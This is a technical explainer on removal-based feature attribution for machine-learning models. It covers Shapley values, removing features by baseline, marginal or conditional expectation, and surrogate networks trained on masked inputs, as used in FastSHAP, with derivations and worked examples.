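# Surrogate Models Trained on Masked Inputs to Explain Another Model's Predictions

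## Asking a model for a prediction from part of its input

A machine-learning model takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a prediction. A model that estimates a patient's risk of death might use age, weight and blood pressure as features, while an image classifier uses pixels. Feature attribution explains a single prediction by assigning each feature a number for its contribution to the result. Many attribution methods find this number by withholding a feature, or a group of features, and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 published methods that work this way, including several of the most widely used, and named them removal-based explanations.

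Most models need every feature to make a prediction, which makes it hard to remove one. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, and each must hold a number. Entering zero for blood pressure does not remove that feature, because the risk model then makes a prediction for a patient whose blood pressure is zero. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the model as "undefined on partial input".

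Explaining a trained model $f$ by removing features therefore requires a second function that can make predictions from only the visible features. The set of visible features is written $S$, and many papers call it a coalition. Covert and colleagues define a subset function $F(x_S)$, which returns a prediction for any $S$ and depends only on the visible values $x_S$. If $F$ also agrees with $f$ when all features are visible, they call it an extension of $f$. Some popular methods use functions that depend on more than the visible values. Blurring part of a photograph, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the "removed" region still affects the output.

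These two requirements leave much of $F$ undetermined. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, and $f$ fixes the value of $F$ only for the full set. The explainer sets the other values by convention.

Training a separate model for every subset of features avoids the convention. Frye and colleagues did this for a dataset with ten yes-or-no features, which took 1,024 random forests. Besides being laborious, this approach produces predictions that do not come from $f$. For that reason, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, find it unsatisfying to treat the result as an explanation of the original model.

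### Three ways to handle the hidden features

Baseline removal fills each hidden feature with a fixed value, such as zero, the average over the data, or grey for a pixel. If $r$ is the list of fixed values and $\bar S$ the set of hidden features, the prediction from a subset is $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. This takes one evaluation of the model and no estimation. The difficulty is choosing $r$. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model that uses sex as an input, with a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes male as 0 and −10 if it codes male as 1, although the prediction is the same. Using the average as the baseline fixes this for linear models, but the average of a sex variable falls between male and female, a value that no record contains. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero.

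Marginal removal fills the hidden features with values drawn from the data, without regard to the visible ones, and averages the predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big]$$

In practice, one copies the input's visible values into each of a set of real records, runs the model on these hybrids and averages the predictions. This amounts to baseline removal averaged over many baselines. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator that fits attributions by weighted regression over sampled subsets, does this by default. The choice of records matters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that compressing the data into a few cluster centres to save time changes the quantity being estimated, rather than just making the estimate rougher.

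Marginal removal is also criticized for these hybrids. One person's weight combined with another person's body mass index may describe nobody who could exist. Such an input is called off-manifold because it falls outside the "data manifold", the region of the input space where real examples lie. Frye and colleagues show the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by combining some pixels of one digit with pixels from others. The resulting images don't resemble anything a person would write. The model was not trained on such images, so training has not constrained its output on them. A variant that draws each hidden feature separately makes the problem worse because it also breaks the correlations among the hidden features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), however, analysts who compared explanations rated that variant the clearest.

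The conditional expectation avoids hybrids. It is the average of $f$ over real inputs that share the visible feature values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid x_S\big]$$

If the visible feature is a weight of 100 kilograms, the average includes only people of that weight, with whatever body mass indices they have.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the attribution method SHAP, relates the three quantities in one derivation. It starts from the conditional expectation, because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, and then simplifies it to make it computable. If the features are independent of one another, the conditional expectation becomes marginal removal. If the model is also linear, marginal removal becomes baseline removal with the average as the baseline. Features in real data are rarely independent,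 and when they are dependent, marginal removal and the conditional expectation lead to different attributions, as the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses. A method's documentation may name one quantity while its code computes another.

### From subsets to scores

Each convention produces a value function $v$, which assigns to every subset $S$ of the features the prediction $v(S)$ made from those features. With $d$ features, $v$ has $2^d$ values, too many to read, so a method must condense them into one number per feature. The most popular way to do this is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

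Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay one employee fairly, let the staff arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when that employee walks in, and average the rise over all possible orders of arrival. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is likewise its average effect on the value function over all orders in which features can be added:

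$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, and the bracketed term is the change from adding $i$ to $S$.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists them. The values add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the prediction with every feature visible and the prediction with none visible. Two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value. A feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero. If one value function is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values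 are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The four conditions apply to $v$, not $f$, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Every removal convention yields Shapley values that satisfy all four conditions, so no one can use the uniqueness proof to choose among conventions.

### Two features that usually agree

An example with two features that are equal 90% of the time illustrates the differences. It adapts one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), in which the two features are always equal.

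Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and out of 100 typical records, 45 are (1,1), 45 are (0,0), 5 are (1,0) and 5 are (0,1). The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$. The input to explain is (1,1), for which the model returns 1.

Suppose only $x_2 = 1$ is visible. With a baseline of zero, the hidden $x_1$ becomes 0, and the prediction is $f(0,1) = 0$. Marginal removal draws $x_1$ from all 100 records. It is 1 in 50 of them, so the average prediction is 0.5. The conditional expectation uses only the 50 records with $x_2 = 1$. In 45 of them $x_1$ is also 1, so the average prediction is 0.9.

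Two features can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the mean of two differences. For the conditional expectation, $x_1$ raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1 when it comes first and from 0.9 to 1 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3. Feature $x_2$ raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 when it comes first and doesn't change it when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2.

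| | Zero baseline | Marginal removal | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, nothing visible | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction, only $x_1$ visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction, only $x_2$ visible | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Prediction, both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The model, the input and the formula are the same in every column. The zero baseline distributes a total of 1 because its starting prediction is 0, while the other two distribute 0.5 because they start from the average prediction. Marginal removal and the conditional expectation differ in a single entry, 0.5 against 0.9, and that entry alone moves 0.2 of credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, a feature that $f$ does not use. (Whether that is a mistake or the right answer is a long-running dispute, in which Janzing and colleagues side with marginal removal.)

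Half of the hybrids that marginal removal creates here are (0,1), a combination that makes up only 5% of the real records, so they are mildly off-manifold. This does no harm, because $f(x) = x_1$ applies the same simple rule to every input.

That assurance does not extend to complicated models. Frye and colleagues built a test from 10,000 artificial points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. Because the first five features made a point an outlier, the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five received the five largest Shapley values. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds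 at the highest. The conditional expectation did far better at every noise level. Marginal removal did worse because pasting features from a point with hidden value 1 into a point with hidden value 0 creates an outlier, which is what the model was trained to detect.

The test leans towards the conditional expectation because its standard of correctness comes from how the researchers generated the data, not from how the forest computes its score. It still shows that hybrids can change an explanation by a lot, and in a direction nobody intended.

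### Learning the average

Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional expectation in that test because they had defined the data distribution themselves. For real data, the distribution is unknown. One approach is to average the predictions for records that match the visible values, but this rarely works beyond simple cases such as two binary features. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a dataset may contain only one person who is 5.879 feet tall, the person whose prediction needs explaining. Accepting near matches requires a definition of "near", and matches still become scarcer as more features become visible. Other researchers assume that the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, or train a generative model to produce plausible hidden values and then run $f$ on many of them.

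A surrogate model estimates the average directly. It is a second model, $g$, which receives an input with some features hidden and a mask of ones and zeros marking which features are visible. It is trained to predict the output of the original model, $f$, on the complete input. Because $g$ doesn't receive the hidden values, its squared-error loss is lowest when it returns the conditional expectation, which is the mean of $f$'s outputs over all inputs with the same visible values. In the two-feature example, when $g$ receives only $x_2 = 1$, its target is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so training pushes its output towards 0.9. One network covers every subset of features, and each prediction takes a single evaluation.

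But $f(x) = x_1$ never returns 0.9. That number depends on the outputs of $f$, on how often $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in the data, and, in practice, on any errors $g$ learned in training. Does an explanation based on such numbers describe the behaviour of the original model, the data, or the surrogate?

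## How a surrogate is trained, and the case that it measures the original model

Researchers who use surrogates answer that a number like 0.9 describes the original model as it behaves on real data. The conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$ depends on the model $f$ and the distribution of the data, and training a surrogate does not change it. On this view, the surrogate $g$ estimates that value, as a sample average estimates a population average. The estimate can be inaccurate, and researchers can try to measure its error.

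In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prefer surrogates partly because the resulting explanations reflect how the model depends on the information each feature communicates, rather than on the feature's place in the model's formula. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ receives 0.2 because it is informative about $f$'s output, although $f(x) = x_1$ never uses it.

If this is right, two teams explaining the same $f$ on the same data should end up with the same surrogate, given enough records and large enough networks, even if their architectures differ. A change in $f$ changes the target, so each model needs its own surrogate. Frye and colleagues note that their other method, a generative model of the data, can instead be reused for every model trained on those data.

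The argument depends on a proof that training leads $g$ to the conditional expectation. The proof is for an ideal surrogate, the function that minimises the training loss given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

### One training step

Training a surrogate takes the original model and a collection of inputs. It takes no labels. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw an input $x$ from the data and look up $f(x)$, the original model's output on the complete input.
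2. Draw a mask at random, independently of $x$.
3. Hide the features that the mask marks with a zero, and pass the rest to $g$.
4. Compare $g$'s output with $f(x)$.
5. Adjust the weights of $g$ to reduce the difference.

In the two-feature example, the records (1,1) and (0,1) become the same input to the surrogate when a mask hides $x_1$, but their targets are 1 and 0. The surrogate learns to output 0.9 as a compromise between them, although no training example has that target.

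During surrogate training, the original model runs only on complete, real inputs, which avoids the hybrid inputs that cause problems for marginal removal. Its output for a record doesn't depend on the mask, so one run per record is enough.

The independence in the second step matters. Suppose a program hid $x_1$ only in records where $x_1 = 0$. The absence of $x_1$ would then give away its value, and $g$ would learn to return 0 where the conditional expectation is 0.9. (Some explanation methods do choose their masks after inspecting the input.)

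The surrogate is trained to match $f$'s output, so it reproduces $f$'s mistakes. Suppose the true label in the two-feature data were always $x_2$, so that $f(x) = x_1$ got one record in ten wrong. A network trained on masked inputs to predict the label would return 1 when only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, and 0.9 when only $x_1 = 1$ is visible. The surrogate returns 0.9 and 1 in those cases, which are the right answers for explaining $f$. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) shows that the two networks give the same outputs when $f$ outputs the true probability of each label.

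### Why squared error leads to the conditional expectation

Write $\bar f(x_S)$ for the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$, and split the error of the surrogate into two parts:

$$f(x) - g(x_S) = \big[f(x) - \bar f(x_S)\big] + \big[\bar f(x_S) - g(x_S)\big]$$

Now square both sides and average over all inputs that share the visible values $x_S$. The second bracket is the same for all of them, since neither $\bar f$ nor $g$ depends on the hidden features. The first bracket averages to zero, by the definition of $\bar f$. The cross term is therefore zero, which leaves

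$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2 \mid x_S\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) \mid x_S\big) + \big(\bar f(x_S) - g(x_S)\big)^2$$

The first term is the variance of $f$'s output among inputs that look the same after masking. It does not depend on $g$, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the squared difference between the surrogate and the conditional expectation, which is zero only when the two are equal.

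With only $x_2 = 1$ visible in the example, $f$'s output is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A surrogate that returns 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09, the lowest possible. One that returns 1, the most common target, has a loss of 0.10. One that returns 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, which is the minimum of 0.09 plus 0.4², the squared gap between 0.5 and 0.9.

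A surrogate's loss is therefore hard to judge without knowing the lowest achievable loss. Frye and colleagues could compute this floor from the records of their ten-feature survey of drug use, and it was 0.0436. On most datasets the floor is unknown, so a loss of 0.05 might be nearly perfect or poor. However, two candidates tested on the same records and subsets share the same floor, so the difference between their losses is the difference between their squared gaps, apart from sampling noise. This lets Frye and colleagues rank methods on data whose conditional distribution is unknown.

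The derivation averages over the true distribution of the data, but training uses a finite sample. If the visible features match only one person in the sample, as a height of 5.879 feet did in the earlier example, the surrogate gets the lowest training loss by memorising $f$'s output for that person. The usual methods for preventing overfitting stop this. Frye and colleagues, for instance, chose the size and learning rate of their surrogates by the loss on held-out records. Training in effect sets how closely records must match to be averaged together, whereas the analyst would have to choose this in the direct averaging method.

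### Class probabilities, and which way round to compare them

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and for these outputs researchers usually replace the squared error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_y f_y \log \frac{f_y}{g_y}$$

Here $f_y$ and $g_y$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class $y$. Both Jethani and colleagues and Covert, Kim and Lee train their surrogates this way. The loss splits much as before. Put $\bar f$ between $f$ and $g$ by writing $\log(f_y/g_y)$ as $\log(f_y/\bar f_y) + \log(\bar f_y/g_y)$, and average over the hidden features. In the second part only $f_y$ varies, and its average is $\bar f_y$. The result is

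$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x) \,\|\, g(x_S)) \mid x_S\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x) \,\|\, \bar f(x_S)) \mid x_S\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar f(x_S) \,\|\, g(x_S)\big)$$

Again the first term does not depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g = \bar f$. In the example, the minimum loss is about 0.325 (with natural logarithms), and the best output is still 0.9.

The order of the two arguments matters. With the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, f)$, the average over hidden features falls on $\log f_y$ instead of $f_y$, and the minimum moves to

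$$g_y(x_S) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f_y(x) \mid x_S]\big)$$

This is a geometric average of $f$'s probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the example is softened so that $f$ outputs 0.99 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0.01 when $x_1 = 0$, then when only $x_2 = 1$ is visible, the conditional expectation is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, while the reverse divergence leads to 0.975. The softening is needed because, with outputs of exactly 0 and 1, the reverse divergence is infinite for every surrogate that outputs a probability strictly between them. Both surrogates would have trained without trouble, but only the one that outputs 0.892 estimates the average of $f$.

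Analysts often explain classifiers on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\log(p/(1-p))$. The result then depends on whether the averaging comes before or after this conversion. In the softened example, the average prediction is 0.892, which has log-odds of 2.11, but the average of the individual log-odds is 3.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.975. So a surrogate fitted by squared error to $f$'s log-odds converges to 3.68, while one fitted to $f$'s probabilities and converted afterwards gives 2.11. Both surrogates learn a correct conditional expectation, the first of $f$'s log-odds and the second of its probabilities. Jethani and colleagues define their value function by averaging first and then converting.

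The same thing happens with any curved transformation. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, work with insurance data, where a common model predicts the number of claims as the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Hiding the last feature, $x_q$ with weight $\beta_q$, leaves

$$\exp\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{j<q} \beta_j x_j\Big)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\beta_q x_q) \mid x_1, \dots, x_{q-1}\big]$$

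The last factor can depend on the visible features in any way. So even though $f$ is the exponential of a weighted sum, the averaged model generally is not, and a surrogate restricted to that form could not represent it.

### Telling the network which features are hidden

The surrogate and the original model both need some number in place of a hidden feature, but only the surrogate can learn during training what that number means, provided it can tell hidden features from visible ones.

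Filling the slot with zero and doing nothing else can fail this test. In the two-feature example, the input (0,1) could be a complete record with $x_1 = 0$, for which the right answer is 0, or a record with $x_1$ hidden, for which the right answer is 0.9. The surrogate must return one number for both. If all four subsets are equally likely, that number is 0.82, so the surrogate would disagree badly with $f$ on the complete record.

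Giving $g$ the mask as extra inputs, a one or a zero beside each feature, removes the ambiguity. So does filling the slot with a value that the data cannot contain. Frye and colleagues used −1, and Jethani and colleagues also specify an out-of-range value.

Transformers offer a third way. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 196 of them in a 14 by 14 grid. In an operation called attention, it updates its representation of each patch by taking a weighted average over all patches, with weights computed from the image. Covert, Kim and Lee set the score of every hidden patch to minus infinity before the network converts scores to weights, so the patch's weight is exactly zero. They do this in every layer, so nothing from a hidden patch reaches the representation of a visible one, and the output is the same as if the network had received only the visible patches.

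Any vision transformer can run this way without further training, so Covert, Kim and Lee tested whether a surrogate is needed. On three image datasets, they removed random patches and measured the KL divergence from the predictions on whole images, comparing attention masking with alternatives such as zeroed pixels and random patches from other images. Most methods did well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. Beyond that, the methods without further training drifted away from the original predictions. The two versions fine-tuned on masked images, one with attention masking and one with zeroed patches, did about equally well and beat the rest at every level of removal. For these classifiers, then, training on masked inputs mattered more than how missing patches were encoded. The measured divergence includes the unavoidable part of the loss, but that part is the same for every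 method, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

(A developer can also train the original model on masked inputs from the start, and then it needs no surrogate. This does nothing for a model that already exists.)

### Drawing the subsets

The second step of training leaves open how to draw the mask. In the ideal case, where the network can represent any function, the choice makes no difference as long as every subset has some chance of being drawn. The total loss is a sum of the losses for the individual subsets, weighted by their probabilities of being drawn. The network can minimise each loss separately, and the conditional expectation minimises each one whatever its weight.

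A real network has to compromise, so its output depends on how often each subset of features is drawn in training. In the zero-filled example, the surrogate cannot distinguish a complete record (0,1) from one whose first feature is masked. If the four subsets are equally likely, it returns 0.82 for this input. If the number of visible features is drawn first, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, complete records appear more often and the output falls to 0.75. If the network could tell the two cases apart, it would return 0 for the complete record and 0.9 for the masked one under both schemes.

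Researchers have used at least four schemes. Frye and colleagues draw each subset with its weight from the Shapley formula, which makes every size from zero to $d-1$ equally likely. Covert, Kim and Lee draw the size uniformly from zero to $d$ and then pick that many patches at random, so a subset of size $k$ has probability

$$p(S) = \frac{1}{(d+1)\binom{d}{k}}$$

Jethani and colleagues sample subsets from the Shapley kernel, the weighting used in KernelSHAP's regression. With $d$ features, the probability that a subset has size $k$ is proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, which favours very small and very large subsets. They chose this kernel because they also sample from it when they later train a network to output Shapley values. Richman and Wüthrich flip a fair coin for each feature, which makes all $2^d$ subsets equally likely.

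When there are many features and every subset is equally likely to be sampled, almost all sampled subsets contain about half the features. With 196 image patches, each patch is shown with probability 1/2, so 98 are visible on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Nearly every training image has between 77 and 119 visible patches.

| Scheme | Used by | Possible sizes with 196 patches | Draws with fewer than 20 patches visible |
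|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | Frye and colleagues | 0 to 195, equally likely | 10% |
| Shapley kernel | Jethani and colleagues | 1 to 195, with size 1 about 49 times as likely as size 98 | 31% |
| Uniform size | Covert, Kim and Lee | 0 to 196, equally likely | 10% |
| Coin flips | Richman and Wüthrich (on nine features) | 98 ± 7 | practically none |

The Shapley formula gives every subset size equal weight, so nearly empty and nearly full subsets matter. About a tenth of the weight in each patch's score goes to subsets with fewer than 20 of the 196 patches. A surrogate $g$ trained only on masks drawn by coin flips would have to extrapolate to these extreme sizes, just as $f$ has to extrapolate on hybrids.

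The Shapley kernel leaves out only two subsets, the empty one and the full one, but the Shapley values must add up to the difference between the predictions for those two. A surrogate trained strictly on subsets drawn from the kernel has to extrapolate both predictions from neighbouring subsets.

### Fixing the two extremes

Richman and Wüthrich deal with these two cases, which are the two in which the conditional expectation is easy to compute. It is $f(x)$ when every feature is visible and the average of $f$ over the whole dataset when none is.

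Their data describe French car insurance policies with nine features, such as the driver's age and bonus-malus level (a premium scale that falls with accident-free years). If a coin flip decides whether to mask each feature, only one draw in 512 leaves all the features visible and one in 512 leaves none. So they use every record three times. The first copy is complete, with $f(x)$ as its target. The second is entirely masked, and its target is the average prediction. The third is masked by coin flips, and its target is again $f(x)$. Every batch contains all three kinds of copy.

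The second copy makes the empty input frequent and also gives $g$ the average target directly. Under ordinary training, an empty input would come with a different target each time, and $g$ would have to average them over many steps.

They mark a hidden feature by setting it to a fixed mask value instead of giving $g$ a separate indicator. The mask values together form an input $m$ that lies within the normal range of the data. This creates the ambiguity described above, because a real policy could equal $m$. The surrogate would then have to return both $f(m)$ and the average prediction for the same input. They remove the conflict by choosing $m$ so that the two agree. Among the records whose prediction lies within 0.1% of the average, they take the one closest to zero on the standardised scale. Categorical features, such as the car's brand, get an extra category that means "hidden".

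This choice of mask value resolves only the fully masked case. When some features are visible, the surrogate still cannot distinguish a visible value that happens to equal its mask value from a hidden one. This may be rare for continuous features, but the surrogate also has to behave differently at $m$ and right next to it. An out-of-range mask value would avoid these problems, and Richman and Wüthrich tried using 2 for every standardised feature. In theory, a large network should do equally well with either kind of value, but in their experience the out-of-range value made training harder and gave worse models. Practice still varies, and both Frye and colleagues and Jethani and colleagues chose out-of-range values.

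Richman and Wüthrich measured losses against the actual claims on policies that neither network had trained on. With all inputs visible, $g$ had a loss of 23.847 and $f$ had 23.849. With all inputs masked, $g$ had 25.446 and the plain average had 25.445. These losses are close, but two models can predict claims equally well and still differ on individual policies. On the training policies the losses differed somewhat more, at 23.802 for $g$ and 23.777 for $f$. Richman and Wüthrich take this as a sign that $f$ had overfitted and that $g$ is a smoothed version of it, good enough to use for prediction itself. If the goal is to explain $f$, including its overfitting, the smoothing is a small error.

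Their surrogate also starts training from the weights of $f$, which is possible when the two networks share an architecture. Covert, Kim and Lee do the same by fine-tuning the original classifier. Starting from these weights saves training time and doesn't change the ideal optimum. A surrogate can also have a different architecture from the original model. In their drug survey, Frye and colleagues explained a random forest using a surrogate that was a neural network with two hidden layers.

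### Where the idea came from

Finance used regression to replace averaging over unknown values before explainability research did. The holder of an American option may exercise it at any time before it expires, so pricing one means comparing, at every point of a simulated future, the gain from exercising now with the expected gain from waiting. Computing that expected gain directly requires running further simulations from each point. Financial mathematicians replaced these further simulations with a fitted regression, and later work used neural networks for the fit. Richman and Wüthrich present their method as an extension of this work. Earlier versions handled one fixed set of known quantities, while theirs handles all subsets at once.

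Surrogates first appeared in explainability as a by-product of L2X, a method introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018). For each input, L2X picks a fixed number of features that carry as much information as possible about the model's output. Measuring that information requires the distribution of the output given only the chosen features, which is impossible to compute for a generic model. L2X therefore uses a trainable family of distributions instead. This gives a lower bound on the information that is exact only when the substitute matches the true distribution, so raising the bound also brings the substitute closer to the true distribution.

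*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) rewrites the L2X objective as the average of $\sum_y f_y(x) \log g_y$, where $g$ receives the input with its hidden features set to zero. Maximising this over $g$ is the same as minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, g)$, because the rest of the divergence does not involve $g$. L2X therefore resembles surrogate training, except that a second network, the selector, chooses the mask after receiving the complete input and trains together with $g$. The derivation above assumed a mask drawn independently of the input, so it does not carry over to L2X as it stands.

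Frye and colleagues independently developed the surrogate in 2020. They wanted Shapley values, which require a prediction for every subset of features, not just the most informative one, so they drew masks at random instead of using a selector. Covert, Kim and Lee adopt their name "surrogate".

*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, then grouped L2X, its successor REAL-X (which trains its surrogate differently) and the proposal of Frye and colleagues as one technique for approximating $\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S]$. Jethani and colleagues credit that work with the proof that this expectation minimizes the KL loss, and Covert, Kim and Lee adapt its argument to vision transformers. The result holds for every subset the sampling scheme can draw and for almost every input from the data distribution, but a finite training run may not reach the minimum.

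## The case from cost: surrogates inside fast Shapley estimators

Speed is another reason to use a surrogate. Shapley values depend on the value function $v(S)$ at many subsets $S$, and marginal removal computes each $v(S)$ by averaging the original model's outputs over background records. With 100 background records, an estimator that samples 2,000 subsets runs the model 200,000 times to explain one prediction. A surrogate returns each $v(S)$ in a single run, so the same estimator needs 2,000 runs. Jethani and colleagues list speed first among their reasons for making a surrogate the default in FastSHAP.

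Removing features with a fixed baseline also takes one run per subset, so a surrogate is no faster. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It took 453.69 minutes with a zero baseline and 460.10 minutes with a surrogate. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer a surrogate to averaging over many records, which matters to analysts who have already rejected fixed baselines.

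The saving matters most in methods that query the value function millions of times, as FastSHAP and its descendants do during training.

### Shapley values as the solution to a regression

KernelSHAP and FastSHAP both use a result that Charnes, Golany and colleagues published in 1988, which shows that Shapley values solve a weighted regression. The regression looks for one number per feature such that, for every subset, the numbers of the visible features add up as closely as possible to the change in the prediction:

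$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

The weight is the Shapley kernel:

$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The empty subset and the full one enter only through the constraint.

The two-feature example shows what the constraint does. Under the conditional expectation, the prediction is 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with only $x_1$ visible, 0.9 with only $x_2$ visible and 1 with both. Only the two single-feature subsets enter the sum, with equal weights, so the regression minimises $(0.5-\phi_1)^2+(0.4-\phi_2)^2$. Without the constraint, the solution is $\phi_1=0.5$ and $\phi_2=0.4$. These values fit both subsets perfectly but add up to 0.9, although revealing both features raises the prediction by only 0.5. The constraint takes 0.2 off each value, which leaves 0.3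 and 0.2, the same Shapley values we got earlier by averaging over the two orders.

KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of subsets, and its estimate approaches the true Shapley values as the sample grows. However, it must repeat the whole computation for each prediction it explains.

### Training a network to output Shapley values

FastSHAP replaces the separate regressions with an explainer model, a network that takes a complete input and returns a Shapley value for every feature in one pass. This is a form of amortized estimation, in which the analyst trains the network once so that each later explanation takes very little computation.

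The obvious way to train such a network is to give it many inputs along with their exact Shapley values, but computing those values is the expense that the method is meant to avoid. FastSHAP instead trains the explainer on the regression error itself, averaged over inputs and classes:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

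Here $\theta$ stands for the explainer's weights, $v_{x,y}(S)$ is the surrogate's prediction for class $y$ when only the features of $x$ in $S$ are visible, and $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ is the explainer's score for feature $i$. The subsets $S$ are sampled from the Shapley kernel. In its simplest form, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw an input $x$, a class $y$ and a subset $S$.
2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get a score for every feature.
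3. Add the same amount to every score so that the scores add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.
4. Query the surrogate for $v(S)$, and compare $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$ with the sum of the scores of the features in $S$.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared difference.

The surrogate's weights stay fixed during this phase, and the original model doesn't run at all. It affects the explainer only through the surrogate.

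Jethani and colleagues prove that an ideal explainer returns exact Shapley values. The loss is an average over inputs, and a network that can represent any function can minimise each input's part separately. Each part is the regression above, which has a single solution. As with the surrogate, the proof assumes enough data and perfect training. The explainer converges to the Shapley values of whatever value function it was given, so if the surrogate is wrong about some subset, the explainer learns that error too.

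The proof also requires the Shapley values to change continuously with the input. A neural-network surrogate meets this condition because its outputs are continuous and Shapley values are weighted sums of them. This matters for the paper's tabular experiments, where two of the four original models are boosted decision trees, whose outputs jump when a feature crosses a threshold.

### Making the scores add up

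The third step, called additive efficient normalization, enforces the constraint of the regression. It divides the gap between the required total and the actual total equally among the features:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Big(v(D)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j\Big)$$

Suppose the explainer returns 0.36 and 0.22 in the two-feature example. The total is 0.58 and should be 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.04 from each score, giving 0.32 and 0.18. This reduces the squared distance from the true values, 0.3 and 0.2, from 0.06² + 0.02² = 0.0040 to 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008.

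The correction never increases the distance between the explainer's scores and the true values. All sets of scores with the right total, including the true values, lie on a flat surface (a line, for two features). The correction moves the explainer's scores to the nearest point on that surface, so the old scores, the new scores and the true values form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the old scores to the true values.

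Jethani and colleagues measured how much normalization helps on data from a 1994 United States census, with 12 features per person. The estimates' average distance from the true Shapley values was 0.0501 without normalization, 0.0406 when they applied it only after training, and 0.0229 when they also applied it during training. Adding a penalty to the loss for scores with the wrong total generally made the estimates less accurate.

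Their image experiments, however, use neither the normalization nor the penalty, so the scores need not add up to any particular total. The loss is then the regression without its constraint, for which the ideal scores in the two-feature example were 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, both too high by 0.2. Dropping the constraint always shifts every ideal score equally, because the regression's weights depend only on the size of a subset and so treat all features alike. The image regions keep their ranking, but the size of a score no longer measures how much a region changed the prediction.

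### Reducing the noise in training

A single input, class and subset give a very noisy estimate of how to adjust the explainer's weights. Jethani and colleagues therefore average over several inputs at each step and compute the loss for all classes, which takes no extra surrogate runs because each run returns a probability for every class. They also draw several subsets for each input, between 32 and 64 in the tabular experiments.

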